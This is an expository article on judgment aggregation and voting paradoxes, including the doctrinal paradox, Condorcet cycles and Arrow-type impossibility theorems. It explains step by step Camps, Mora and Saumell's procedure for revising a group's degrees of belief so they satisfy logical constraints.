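# Social choice rules as procedures for revising degrees of belief under logical constraints

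## When a group's majority opinions contradict each other

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' opinions into one decision. Much of it concerns voting rules, and there are many of these because no single rule is obviously right when a ballot has more than two options. *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) presents a procedure that includes several of these rules as special cases. The procedure treats the share of voters who hold an opinion as the degree to which the group believes it. If these degrees conflict with the logical links between the questions, the procedure revises them until they no longer do. Revision is needed because a group's majority opinions can contradict each other even when each member's opinions are consistent.

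### A court and an election

Three judges must decide whether an accused man is guilty. Under the law, he is guilty (proposition t) if and only if he carried out the act (proposition p) and intended to (proposition q).

| | p | q | t (guilty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge has applied the law correctly, yet the majority opinions are that each of the two conditions for guilt holds and that the man is not guilty.

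The court can resolve the contradiction in two ways, which lead to opposite verdicts. It can vote on p and q and derive the verdict from the law, which convicts the accused, or it can vote directly on t, which acquits him. Let x be the fraction of judges who believe both p and q, y the fraction who believe only p, and z the fraction who believe only q. Then the fractions supporting p, q and t are x + y, x + z and x. Voting on the conclusion convicts when x is above one half, and voting on the premises convicts when x + y and x + z are both above one half. So the premise vote convicts everyone the conclusion vote convicts, and also some people the conclusion vote acquits, such as the accused in the court above, where x, y and z are all one third.

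The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager made the problem well known, usually with a contract case in which the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they called it the doctrinal paradox. They suggested that judges who run into it should hold a "metavote" on which way of counting to use, after discussing such things as whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more. This gives a court a procedure but leaves open how the judges should vote in the metavote. Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 had already noticed similar cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*.

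In an example election, fifteen voters rank three options, a, b and c. Six put a first, then b, then c. Five have the order b, c, a, and four have c, a, b. The preference table shows how many voters prefer the option in each row to the option in each column.

| | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefer a | – | 10 | 6 |
| prefer b | 5 | – | 11 |
| prefer c | 9 | 4 | – |

The six and the four all rank a above b, so a beats b by 10 votes to 5. Likewise, b beats c by 11 to 4, and c beats a by 9 to 6. The majority therefore prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. No individual's ranking could contain all three preferences. Whichever option wins, at least nine of the 15 voters would have preferred the same other option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

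### The pattern behind both

The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud saw what such cases have in common decades before Kornhauser and Sager wrote. In June 1952 the economist Kenneth Arrow lectured at a Paris institute where Guilbaud was one of two assistant heads. His subject was his recently published theorem on the impossibility of a satisfactory voting rule. According to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, Guilbaud's response appeared in the same journal issue as the lecture. English-speaking readers long knew the response mainly for a single formula, but *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation* credits him with anticipating the field now called judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can vote on logically connected propositions.

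In *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, Guilbaud (1952) breaks every opinion down into yes-or-no answers to a series of questions. A logical link between the questions then amounts to a list of forbidden combinations of answers. "A implies B", for example, forbids only yes to A with no to B. Although every voter avoids the forbidden combinations, a majority vote taken question by question may produce one. Rankings are only one case of this problem, which Guilbaud calls "universal".

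A group's majority opinions on two questions cannot contradict each other. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and since that member holds both majority answers, the answers must be compatible. Three majorities need not share a member. Guilbaud shows how to construct a contradiction with three questions. The eight possible combinations of answers form the corners of a cube, where an edge joins two corners that differ in a single answer. If three people each hold a different one of the three combinations next to a forbidden corner, each disagrees with the forbidden combination on a different question, so the forbidden answer wins two to one on every question.

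The court example has exactly this structure. Its forbidden combination is yes to p, yes to q and no to t. Judge 1 departs from it only on q, Judge 2 only on p, and Judge 3 only on t. The election has the same structure, with groups of voters in place of individual judges. Suppose each voter is asked whether a is preferable to b, b to c, and c to a. Answering yes to all three is forbidden because the preferences would form a cycle. The six voters answer yes, yes, no; the five answer no, yes, yes; and the four answer yes, no, yes. Any two of these groups outnumber the third, so a majority answers yes to each question.

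For three options, Guilbaud counted every way to assign the six possible rankings to the voters. With three voters, 12 of the 216 ways produce a majority cycle, or 5.6 percent. The figure rises to 8.4 percent for twenty-five voters and levels off just under 9 percent for very large electorates. The count treats every ranking as equally likely, so it predicts little about real elections. Guilbaud used it as a benchmark. If cycles turned up much more than one time in ten, he thought it would be worth looking for something in the group that sets its members against one another in this particular way.

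Kornhauser and Sager (2004) object to treating preferences, on which each person is the final authority, like judgments, which are right or wrong by some standard outside the person. *The Many as One* gives the example of three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food; Patricia thinks the bistro's is better, Lisa the rib restaurant's. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. Majorities of two to one think that food is what matters and that the ribs are better, yet a majority of two to one wants the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should go to the bistro and don't need to reconcile their reasons.

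That seems right, and it means that a contradiction among majority opinions needs repair only if the group has to stand by all of them. The friends can drop the questions about reasons and still have a clear majority for a restaurant. But the fifteen voters express only preferences, so once the majority preferences form a cycle, there is no other vote to decide the winner. If the voters want a winner, they have to set aside at least one majority opinion.

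### Votes as degrees of belief

Question-by-question majority voting discards the size of each majority. It records the 11 to 4 vote for b over c and the 9 to 6 vote for c over a simply as "yes". Camps and colleagues keep the sizes by using the fraction of voters who hold a proposition, which they call its degree of collective belief. In the court, p and q have degree 2/3 and t has 1/3. In the election, "a is preferable to b" has degree 10/15, or about 0.67, "b is preferable to c" has about 0.73, and "c is preferable to a" has 0.60.

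*Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* (2011), the second paper in the series, describes belief in this setting as "a social attribute". A degree of 2/3 for p is a fact about the court, and each judge may still be completely certain of his or her own view. The three fractions are consistent with one another, since a third of the judges hold both p and q. The contradiction appears when someone turns each fraction separately into a yes or a no.

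A proposition and its negation each have a degree. The degrees are balanced if these two add up to 1 for every proposition, as they do when each judge always takes a side. But suppose Judge 2 has no opinion about p and the court counts that as support for neither side. Then p still has degree 2/3 but not-p has 0, so they add up to only 2/3. A sum below 1 means that opinions are missing, and a sum above 1 means that there is a contradiction, as when a careless voter's ballot affirms both that a is preferable to b and that it is not. Allowing sums above 1 is useful even if all the voters are careful, because the main version of the revision procedure only raises degrees and can push a sum above 1.

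The logical links are the constraints, which the papers call the "doctrine". In the court there is one constraint, that t is true exactly when p and q both are. The procedure needs it in a standard form, as a set of clauses. A clause is a constraint of the form "at least one of these propositions is true". The court's constraint becomes three of them:

- not-t or p
- not-t or q
- t or not-p or not-q

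The first two clauses state that a guilty man must satisfy each condition, and the last states that a man who satisfies both is guilty. Each clause also works as a rule of inference, since if all its members but one are false, the remaining one must be true. The last clause therefore lets us infer t from p and q, not-q from p and not-t, and not-p from q and not-t. The court's majority opinions were p, q and not-t, which make every member of that clause false.

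The election works the same way. When nobody ranks two options equal, "b is preferable to a" is the negation of "a is preferable to b". The requirement that preferences form a ranking then includes the clause "b is preferable to a, or c is preferable to b, or a is preferable to c". The fifteen voters reject each of these three statements by majority.

The last step turns the degrees back into decisions. A proposition's acceptability is its degree minus the degree of its negation. The group accepts the proposition if its acceptability is positive, rejects it if negative, and leaves it undecided if zero. The figures for the court are as follows.

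| Proposition | Degree | Degree of negation | Acceptability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1/3 | accepted |
| q | 2/3 | 1/3 | +1/3 | accepted |
| t | 1/3 | 2/3 | –1/3 | rejected |

When the degrees are balanced, this is the same as majority rule. A cautious group can also set a margin and treat a proposition as undecided unless its acceptability exceeds that margin in either direction. With a margin of one half, the court would avoid contradiction, but only by leaving all three propositions undecided. A set of decisions respects a clause if it accepts at least one member of the clause or leaves at least two undecided, so a group that rejects every member but one must accept the last one.

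In these terms, the task is to start from the degrees of belief given by the votes and find new ones, as close to the old as possible, that lead to decisions satisfying every clause. A voting rule is then a way of revising degrees of belief. Impossibility theorems descended from Arrow's theorem show that, for many sets of constraints, the revision cannot treat each question in isolation, so votes about q and t can change the group's decision about p. The constraints stay fixed in these papers, whereas they may change in the better-known theory of belief revision.

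The series grew out of a workshop on judgment aggregation held in Barcelona in December 2009, which Camps, Mora and Saumell attended. They finished the first version of the general method in July 2010. Part of it already existed under other names. For rankings, it is essentially a voting method that Markus Schulze introduced in 1997, and for sorting items into groups, one version of it is a standard technique of cluster analysis. The 2011 paper varied the constraints to express different ideas of what makes an option the one to choose, and obtained both familiar and new voting rules. It was published in the *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* as Saumell, Camps and Mora (2014). Later that year, *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting* (2014) applied the approach to ballots on which voters rank the options and also mark which ones they approve of.

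## Why no rule can decide each question separately

Majority voting settles linked questions one at a time. When the court votes on whether the accused intended his act, it counts only the opinions on that question. Social choice theorists call a rule independent if the group's decision on each proposition depends only on the individual opinions about that proposition. Rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity, or that let one member decide everything, are also independent. For rankings of three or more options, and for many other sets of linked questions, the only independent rule that avoids contradictions and respects unanimous opinions is to let one member decide everything, so changing the majority threshold does not solve the problem in these cases.

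That is unwelcome, because independence protects a vote against tactics. Suppose the court derives its verdict from majority votes on p and q. Judge 1, who believes p but not q, thinks the man should go free, but the court is about to convict him. If Judge 1 pretends to doubt p, the vote on p fails by two to one and the man goes free. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, report a general theorem that, if members may hold any consistent opinions, a rule is safe from this kind of misreporting exactly when it is independent and extra support for a proposition never counts against it. Independence also prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing one decision by adding or withdrawing other questions, as Mongin (2018) points out in *Judgment Aggregation*. The usual objection is that opinions about q bear on what the group should think about t, and an independent rule discards that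 information.

### When only the number of supporters counts

The first theorem of the modern literature is due to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, looked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of opinions that the members might hold, provided each member is consistent and takes a side on everything.
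- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which opinions.
- Systematicity: the rule is independent and applies the same standard to every proposition.
- Rationality: the group accepts a proposition or its negation in every case, never both, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.

They proved that no rule meets them all if the questions include two unconnected propositions and their conjunction. The court is such a case, since t is equivalent to "p and q", and its three judges are enough for the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together require a rule to accept both or neither of any two propositions with the same number of supporters. Judges 1 and 3 believe p, Judges 2 and 3 believe q, and Judges 1 and 2 believe not-t. Each of these propositions has two supporters, so the court accepts all three or none. If it accepts all three, it finds that both conditions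 for guilt hold but that the man is not guilty. If it accepts none, it has to accept their negations, so it finds that neither condition holds but that he is guilty.

The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that accepts a proposition only when all three judges do, or only when exactly one does. It extends to courts of other sizes too. A larger odd court can be formed by adding pairs of judges, one of whom believes p, q and t while the other rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter to each of p, q and not-t, so the three remain equally supported. In an even court, the judges can be split equally over t, so that t and not-t have the same number of supporters and the court has to accept both or neither.

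Systematicity is the proof's weakest assumption. It lets the proof compare p, a finding of fact, with not-t, an acquittal, though a court might well want different standards for the two. *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* (Mongin 2012) treats systematicity as questionable and independence as easier to defend. The impossibility would not be very troubling if it depended on treating all propositions alike.

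### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem needs no such condition. The version for rankings without ties concerns rules that turn every possible combination of the voters' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. If, for any two options x and y, the group prefers x to y whenever all the voters do, and its preference between x and y depends only on the voters' preferences between them, then there is one voter whose ranking is always the group's.

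*Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) gives a general argument from which a proof for three options a, b and c follows. A set of voters is decisive for "a over b" if the group prefers a to b whenever exactly these voters do. Independence makes this definition meaningful, since voters' opinions about other pairs cannot affect the result.

A set of voters that is decisive for one of the six preferences among the options a, b and c is decisive for all of them. Let S be decisive for a over b. Suppose the members of S rank the options a, b, c, and everybody else ranks them b, c, a. The group prefers a to b because S does and b to c because everyone does, so it must prefer a to c. Only the members of S have that preference, so S is decisive for a over c. With other rankings, the same reasoning leads from a over c to b over c, then to b over a, c over a, c over b, and back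 to a over b. If S is not decisive, then the set of all the other voters is, because the group must prefer one of any two options to the other.

A decisive set U can be divided into two parts, S and T. Let the voters in S rank the options b, c, a, those in T rank them c, a, b, and everyone outside U rank them a, b, c. These are the three rankings from the fifteen-voter election. Exactly the members of U prefer c to a, so the group does too. It cannot also prefer a to b and b to c, because that would complete a cycle. So it prefers either b to a, which only the voters in S do, or c to b, which only the voters in T do. One of the two parts is therefore decisive. The set of all voters is decisive by unanimity, so repeating the division from there eventually leaves a single decisive voter, d.

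We still need to show that d prevails when some voters agree with d. Suppose d and some allies prefer a to b, and the remaining voters prefer b to a. Let d rank the options a, c, b, the allies c, a, b, and the remaining voters c, b, a. The group prefers a to c because d alone does, and c to b because everyone does, so it prefers a to b. By independence, this holds however the voters rank c. The same argument works for every other pair, so d is a dictator.

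The proof relies on a chain of inferences that connects every proposition with every other, and on three propositions that cannot all be true together, though any two of them can. These features have little to do with preferences as such, so other kinds of linked questions may have them too.

### Which links between questions cause the trouble

A set of propositions is a minimal contradictory set if the constraints forbid accepting all its members but allow accepting any smaller selection of them. Apart from pairs such as p and not-p, the court has three: {p, q, not-t}, {t, not-p} and {t, not-q}. Negating every member of these sets gives the court's three clauses. For example, {p, q, not-t} becomes "t or not-p or not-q". This holds in general, because forbidding a group from accepting every member of a set means requiring at least one member to be false. Each minimal contradictory set therefore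 matches a prime clause, which is a clause that the constraints imply but would no longer imply if any member were removed.

Nehring and Puppe (2010) state in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* that, with an odd number of voters, question-by-question majority voting is always consistent if and only if every minimal contradictory set has two members.

One half of the proof uses Guilbaud's point that majority opinions on two questions cannot contradict each other. If every minimal contradictory set has two members, any contradiction among majority opinions would include one between just two of them, so majority opinions are consistent. The other half extends his three-person construction to any minimal contradictory set with three or more members. If the voters form three groups, any two of which make a majority, and each group rejects a different one of three members and accepts the rest of the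 set, then every voter is consistent because the set is minimal, yet a majority accepts each member.

Majority voting works for questions such as whether to spend at least one million, at least two million or at least three million, because the only possible contradictions are between pairs of answers, like wanting to spend at least two million but not at least one. The wording of the questions matters as well as their subject. Nehring and Puppe give an example with rankings that may contain ties. Instead of comparing options in pairs, voters say whether each set of options consists of some option and everything they rank no higher than it. A voter with the ranking a, b, c says yes to {c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. Contradictions again involve only pairs of answers, so majority voting is consistent. In the fifteen-voter election, however, no set except {a, b, c} gets more than six votes, so the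 new questions replace the cycle with a three-way tie, which doesn't help anyone choose.

Majority voting can therefore produce contradictions only through clauses with more than two members. But clauses are also rules of inference, and the revision procedure passes belief along every prime clause, including those that produce the contradictions.

The same inferences decide whether an independent rule of any kind can succeed. Say that p conditionally entails t if some minimal contradictory set contains both p and not-t. In the court p does so, because anyone who already believes q can infer t from p. In the proof of Arrow's theorem, conditional entailments led from a over b through all the other preferences and back again. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, and Dokow and Holzman independently found the general result. Consider rules that allow any consistent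 individual opinions, always produce consistent and complete decisions, respect unanimity and are independent. For groups of three or more, dictatorships are the only such rules if and only if two conditions hold:

- Chains of conditional entailments lead from every proposition to every other.
- The constraints do not consist entirely of requirements that the number of true propositions in some set be even, or that it be odd.

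The second condition excludes an exception. Suppose a committee of three votes on p, on q, and on whether p and q have the same answer. An odd number of these three propositions must be true. The committee can avoid contradiction by accepting each proposition that an odd number of members believe, but then a proposition with one supporter passes and a proposition with two fails. Nehring and Puppe exclude such rules by requiring that extra support never turn a proposition's acceptance into rejection, and the condition about chains is then enough on its own.

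Arrow's theorem follows because rankings meet both conditions. For three options, the chain through all six preferences satisfies the first condition, and with more options, overlapping triples connect the rest. The second condition holds because of the number of rankings. If the constraints only required an even or odd number of certain propositions to be true, the number of permitted combinations would be a power of two, but k options have k! rankings, which is not a power of two for any k above two. The match with Arrow's original theorem, which allows ties, is slightly looser because, as Dietrich and List note, independence in their framework is a stronger condition than Arrow's when voters may be indifferent.

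Surprisingly, the court can decide each question separately. Dokow and Holzman list its conditional entailments and find that rejecting p, q or t can imply further rejections but never that another of them is true. As a result, a rule that accepts p, q or t only if every judge accepts it is independent, treats the judges equally and never contradicts the law. With the three judges of the example, the court then rejects all three propositions and acquits. The only other independent rules that respect unanimity work the same way but ignore some of the judges. Such rules are of limited use, because a court of nine could find that the accused didn't carry out the act even if eight judges were convinced that he did.

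It is also fragile. If the judges must also decide whether at least one of p and q holds, perhaps because a lesser charge requires only that, the chains are complete and Dokow and Holzman's theorem leaves only dictatorship. Mongin shows that the same happens if the judges vote on the law itself together with the facts. That case doesn't arise for Camps and colleagues, who hold the constraints fixed. Even when a group must simply elect exactly one of three candidates and each voter names one, Nehring and Puppe's result implies that no rule except dictatorship can settle each candidate's election separately, if the rule respects unanimity and extra support never hurts a candidate.

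Dropping the unanimity requirement adds few possible rules. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, describes earlier theorems by Pauly and van Hees and by Dietrich that do not assume unanimity. For certain sets of questions, they leave only dictatorships and rules that return the same decisions whatever the members think. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's classification to rules that need not respect unanimity. It also determines when dictatorships are the only rules left for constraints that restrict only the number of true propositions.

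### One person's beliefs

A single person faces the same difficulty when she turns degrees of belief into plain beliefs. If she believes whatever is probable enough, her beliefs can contradict one another, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 shows. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing. With a threshold slightly below that, she believes of each ticket that it will lose, but she also knows that one of them will win.

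*From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) traces this paradox and the voting paradoxes to a common source. It considers rules that turn a person's degrees of belief into a set of beliefs, and sets four requirements. The rule should work for any degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. The resulting beliefs should be consistent and complete. Whether the person believes a proposition should depend only on their degree of belief in it. If every degree of belief is already 0 or 1, the rule should leave the person's beliefs unchanged. Except in limiting cases, no rule satisfies all four.

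Suppose a rule could decide whether to accept each proposition from its degree of belief alone. A committee could then treat the share of its members who accept a proposition as a degree of belief and apply the rule to these shares, which obey the laws of probability because each member is consistent. The committee would have a rule that decides each proposition separately, respects unanimity and always gives consistent and complete decisions. If the questions are linked closely enough, any such rule must be a dictatorship. But a rule that uses only the shares cannot single out one member, so the supposed rule cannot exist for these questions.

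The analogy also works in the other direction, with possible states of the world in the role of voters. If three equally likely possibilities replace the three judges, the court's degrees of collective belief become one person's degrees of belief. She has only these degrees to go on, because nothing in her case corresponds to the list of who believes what. Camps and colleagues work from the same limited information, so their procedure must also break one of the four requirements.

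Arguably, the least bad solutions either drop the requirement that each belief depend only on the degree of belief in that proposition, or relax the requirement that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs. If a person keeps both requirements and gives up completeness instead, the one rule left is to believe only what they are certain of.

### Ways out

List and Pettit consider what a group gains by dropping each of their conditions. A group could give up equal treatment and appoint one member to decide, perhaps only when the majority opinions are inconsistent. It could also accept contradictory propositions, but it could then hardly act on them. Dropping one of the other conditions is more promising.

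One possibility is to restrict the opinions that members may hold. List's *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (2002) shows that majority voting is consistent for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, its supporters are all on one side and its opponents all on the other. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything. The court's judges cannot form such a line. Only Judge 3 accepts t, so Judge 3 must stand at one end. Judges 1 and 3 support p, so Judge 1 would have to stand next to Judge 3, but Judges 2 and 3 support q, so Judge 2 would have to stand there too. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might produce such an ordering of opinions, but this isn't guaranteed.

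Another is to let the group leave some questions open. Let k be the size of the largest minimal contradictory set, and suppose the group accepts only propositions that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Then fewer than 1/k of the members dissent from each accepted proposition. If the group accepted every proposition in a minimal contradictory set, the dissenters together would be fewer than the whole group, so someone would support the entire set, which a consistent person cannot do. The group is therefore never inconsistent, but it may decide very little. In the court k is 3, and p, q and not-t each have exactly two thirds support, so none is accepted. In the lottery k is a million, so the threshold is 0.999999, exactly the ticket holder's degree of belief that any particular ticket will lose. The ticket holder therefore ends up with no belief about whether that ticket will lose.

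Finally, the group can give up independence. The court does so when it votes on p and q and derives the verdict from the law. More generally, it can vote on its questions in some order, using the law to derive any answers that the earlier ones determine. The result can then depend on the order. If the court starts with p and q, it convicts. If it votes on t and then p, it acquits and has to conclude that the man lacked the intention, although two judges think he had it. If it votes on t and then q, it acquits and has to conclude that he didn't carry out the act. A vote on the premises can also produce a conclusion that everyone rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. One thinks the device ineffective, one thinks the danger slight, and one can't afford the loss, so each rejects the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each condition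 for the sacrifice, so a vote on the conditions would impose it.

Rules that choose the consistent set of decisions closest to the members' opinions also break independence, but they need no such order. The revision procedure accepts any profile of opinions and gives every voter the same weight, so the conditions it breaks are independence and, to a lesser extent, completeness, since some propositions may stay undecided. It does not need to sort propositions into premises and conclusions, because any prime clause that contains a proposition can raise the group's belief in it. In the fifteen-voter election, the revised degree of belief in "a is preferable to c" can therefore depend on the ten voters who prefer a to b and the eleven who prefer b to c, as well as on the six who prefer a to c.

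## How the revision works, step by step

The procedure starts with a degree of belief for every proposition and every negation, and with the constraints written as clauses. The three-judge court doesn't illustrate it well because its three majorities are all the same size. Camps and colleagues use a larger court with the same law, whose judges divide as follows.

| Share of judges | p (act) | q (intention) | t (guilty) |
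|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | yes | yes | yes |
| 40% | yes | no | no |
| 25% | no | yes | no |
| 5% | no | no | no |

The degrees of belief in p, q and t are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and those in their negations are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. Every judge respects the law, but majorities believe that the accused carried out the act, that he intended to, and that he is not guilty.

### From clauses to inferences

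A clause gives one inference for each of its members, so the court's three clauses give seven in all.

| Clause | Inferences |
|---|---|
| not-t or p | from t to p; from not-p to not-t |
| not-t or q | from t to q; from not-q to not-t |
| t or not-p or not-q | from p and q to t; from p and not-t to not-q; from q and not-t to not-p |

Some of these inferences run from the facts to the verdict, and others from the verdict back to the facts. A judge who is sure that the man did it, and equally sure that he is not guilty, has to conclude that he didn't intend to. Lawyers may find it odd to infer a man's intentions from a verdict. Camps and colleagues reply by citing Kornhauser and Sager's remark that people who deliberate are sometimes more firmly committed to an outcome than to the reasons meant to support it.

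### A single step

Each inference passes belief from its premises to its conclusion by the weakest-premise principle, under which the group should believe the conclusion at least as much as the least believed premise. The judges believe p to degree 0.70 and q to degree 0.55, so they should believe t to at least 0.55. This principle is the source of the minimum in the procedure. It is debatable, since only 30 percent of the judges hold both p and q. It applies only when the premises can all be true together, which is one reason for using prime clauses.

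An inference with a single premise is much less debatable. Every judge who doubts q must also doubt t, so at least 45 percent of the judges must believe not-t, and 70 percent do. If each judge is consistent, the votes already satisfy inferences of this kind, so these inferences can't raise any degree of belief in the first step.

Several inferences may lead to the same conclusion, and each sets a lower limit on how much the group should believe it. The smallest number that satisfies all the limits is the highest of them, so the procedure needs no further principle to justify taking the maximum. Adding the limits instead would be a mistake because it can count the same people twice. In the court example, not-t follows from not-p (0.30) and from not-q (0.45), which sum to 0.75. But 5 percent of the judges believe both not-p and not-q, so the true share who believe not-t is 0.70.

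The revision must also take account of a proposition's original degree. If 70 percent of the judges believe p, it should not replace that figure with the 0.30 that p receives by inference from t. Camps and colleagues therefore add a trivial clause, "p or not-p", for every proposition p. The clause is always true, so it does not change the constraints. Read as an inference, it leads from p to p, so the current degree of p becomes one of the lower limits on the new degree, and no degree can fall.

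The whole step fits into one formula. Let v(m) be the current degree of a proposition or negation m. Then the new degree of p is

v′(p) = the maximum, over all clauses C that contain p, of the minimum of v(not-m) over the other members m of C.

All the new degrees are calculated from the old ones at the same time. In the court this gives the following.

| | Current degree | Degree by inference | New degree |
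|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.70 | from t: 0.30 | 0.70 |
| q | 0.55 | from t: 0.30 | 0.55 |
| t | 0.30 | from p and q: 0.55 | 0.55 |
| not-p | 0.30 | from q and not-t: 0.55 | 0.55 |
| not-q | 0.45 | from p and not-t: 0.70 | 0.70 |
| not-t | 0.70 | from not-p: 0.30; from not-q: 0.45 | 0.70 |

A second step changes nothing. For example, t has gone up to 0.55 and now passes that degree on to p and q, but p already has 0.70 and q already has 0.55. The degrees after the first step are therefore the revised degrees of belief.

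### What the court decides

The acceptability of p is now 0.70 − 0.55 = +0.15, and q and t each have an acceptability of 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15. The court finds that the accused carried out the act but did not intend to, and that he is not guilty. These findings are consistent with the law and differ from the majority's view only on intention.

The clause "t or not-p or not-q", which the majority opinions violated, caused all three increases in degree. The majority opinions p, q and not-t had degrees 0.70, 0.55 and 0.70. Under the clause, any two of them count against the third, with the strength of the weaker of the two. Together, p and not-t count against q with strength 0.70, which is more than the 0.55 in favour of q. The pairs that count against p and not-t both include q, so their strength is only 0.55, less than the 0.70 in favour of each. In this court, then, the revision rejects whichever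 of the three conflicting majority opinions has the least support.

The weakest majority opinion need not be the one about intention. Suppose instead that 45 percent of the judges believe both p and q, 30 percent only p, and 25 percent only q. The majority opinions are then p with 0.75, q with 0.70 and not-t with 0.55. Not-t is now the weakest, so the court drops it and convicts, even though 55 percent of its judges think the man is not guilty.

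If the judges' own opinions respect the law, the revised degree of t is the smaller of the supports for p and q, and the degree of not-t stays where it was. The court therefore convicts if the support for p and the support for q both exceed the share of judges who would acquit. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives an equivalent test, that more judges find the man guilty than doubt the act, and more find him guilty than doubt the intention. The 45 percent case passes, since 45 percent find him guilty, 25 percent doubt the act, and 30 percent doubt the intention. The first court fails, since 30 percent find him guilty, 30 percent doubt the act, and 45 percent doubt the intention.

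This standard lies between the court's two ordinary methods, a direct vote on the verdict and a vote on each premise. If more than half the judges find the man guilty, they outnumber all the others, so the revision convicts whenever a direct vote on the verdict does. Every judge who finds him guilty also believes in the act, so if these judges outnumber those who doubt the act, then those who believe in it do too. The same holds for the intention, so the revision convicts only where a vote on the premises would.

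The original court of three judges produces a tie. One judge finds the man guilty, one doubts the act and one doubts the intention. All six revised degrees are 2/3, so the procedure leaves all three questions undecided. Its authors accept this, and it is hard to see how a method that treats the three conflicting opinions alike could do otherwise, since they have equal support. A real court would still need a rule for such cases, such as treating an undecided verdict as an acquittal.

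### Why the repetition stops

One step was enough in the first court, and Camps and colleagues show that one step is always enough when the judges' own opinions respect the law. Otherwise the procedure may need more steps, because a belief whose degree has just risen can be a premise for another belief.

Suppose that two panels of ten judges each consider a different question about a defendant. Seven judges on the first panel believe that he carried out the act (p), and six on the second believe that he intended to (q). Nobody votes on whether he is guilty (t). The degrees of belief are 0.7 for p and 0.3 for not-p, 0.6 for q and 0.4 for not-q, and 0 for both t and not-t.

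In the first step, p and q raise t from 0 to 0.6, and not-q raises not-t from 0 to 0.4. In the second step, q and the new belief in not-t raise not-p from 0.3 to 0.4. The third step changes nothing. The court then accepts p by 0.7 to 0.4, and both q and t by 0.6 to 0.4, so it convicts. Because there are no direct opinions about guilt, the revision agrees with the vote on the premises. Camps and colleagues note that this agreement generally holds for two panels of equal size in which nobody abstains.

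The repetition must eventually stop. The minimum or maximum of several numbers is always one of those numbers, so a step never creates a new value. The court example has six degrees, counting the negations, and each can take only the six starting values. Since no degree ever falls, each can rise at most five times. At most thirty steps can therefore change anything, and the actual number is usually far smaller. If the step used multiplication or averaging, it could keep producing new values, and the degrees might keep rising without ever reaching final values.

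### The lowest degrees that satisfy every inference

If a step leaves a set of degrees unchanged, the group already believes the conclusion of each inference at least as much as its weakest premise. Many sets of degrees have this property. One of them assigns 1 to every proposition and every negation. It satisfies all of the inferences but is useless, because every acceptability is zero. A theorem justifies stopping at the procedure's own result rather than at one of the others.

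Camps and colleagues prove that the revised degrees are the lowest that satisfy two conditions: none is below its original value, and the step leaves them all unchanged. They are the lowest for every proposition at once, so keeping the increase for one proposition small never requires a larger increase for another.

The proof relies on the fact that raising any of a step's inputs never lowers any of its outputs. This holds because minimums and maximums both behave this way. Let v be the original degrees, and let w be any set of degrees that satisfies the two conditions. Each degree in v is at most equal to the corresponding degree in w. Applying the step to both keeps this true and leaves w unchanged, so v never rises above w as the step is repeated. When v stops rising, it satisfies both conditions itself, because no degree has fallen and another step would change nothing. It is therefore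 the lowest set of degrees that satisfies them.

The theorem implies that the court can work through its inferences one at a time, in any order, and reach the same result. Suppose it raises a conclusion whenever its degree is below that of its weakest premise. By the same argument, no degree can rise above its revised value. The court also cannot stop before reaching the revised degrees, since it would then have found lower degrees that satisfied every inference. This is an advantage over voting on the questions in sequence, where the order can decide the verdict.

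The theorem also shows why averaging opinions causes trouble. If a judge's opinions respect the law, then as degrees of 0 and 1 they satisfy every inference, so the step does not change them. The votes give the average of several such sets of opinions, and that average may not satisfy the inferences. Geometrically, the sets of degrees that satisfy the inferences form a non-convex region, meaning that the average of two points in the region can lie outside it. The slides of a talk by Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), *Dealing with the inconsistencies of judgment aggregation and social choice*, describe the revision as "a sort of non-convex projection", a move from a point outside the region to a particular point inside it.

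### Lowering degrees instead of raising them

The step can raise degrees of belief but never lower them. In the first court, the degrees for each proposition and its negation added up to 1 before the revision and 1.25 after it. One can fairly ask why a contradiction should raise a group's degrees of belief rather than lower them.

The same inferences can also be used to reduce belief. Take the clause "t or not-p or not-q". If the man carried out the act, then either he is guilty or he did not intend to. We can then require that the group believe p no more than it believes the more credible of these two alternatives. In the first court, t has 0.30 and not-q has 0.45, so p must come down from 0.70 to 0.45. In general, a clause that contains not-p limits the degree of p to the maximum degree of the clause's other members. If several clauses set upper limits, the new degree of p is the lowest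 of them. The minimum and maximum therefore swap the roles they have when belief is raised. The trivial clause now sets the current degree as an upper limit, so no degree can rise.

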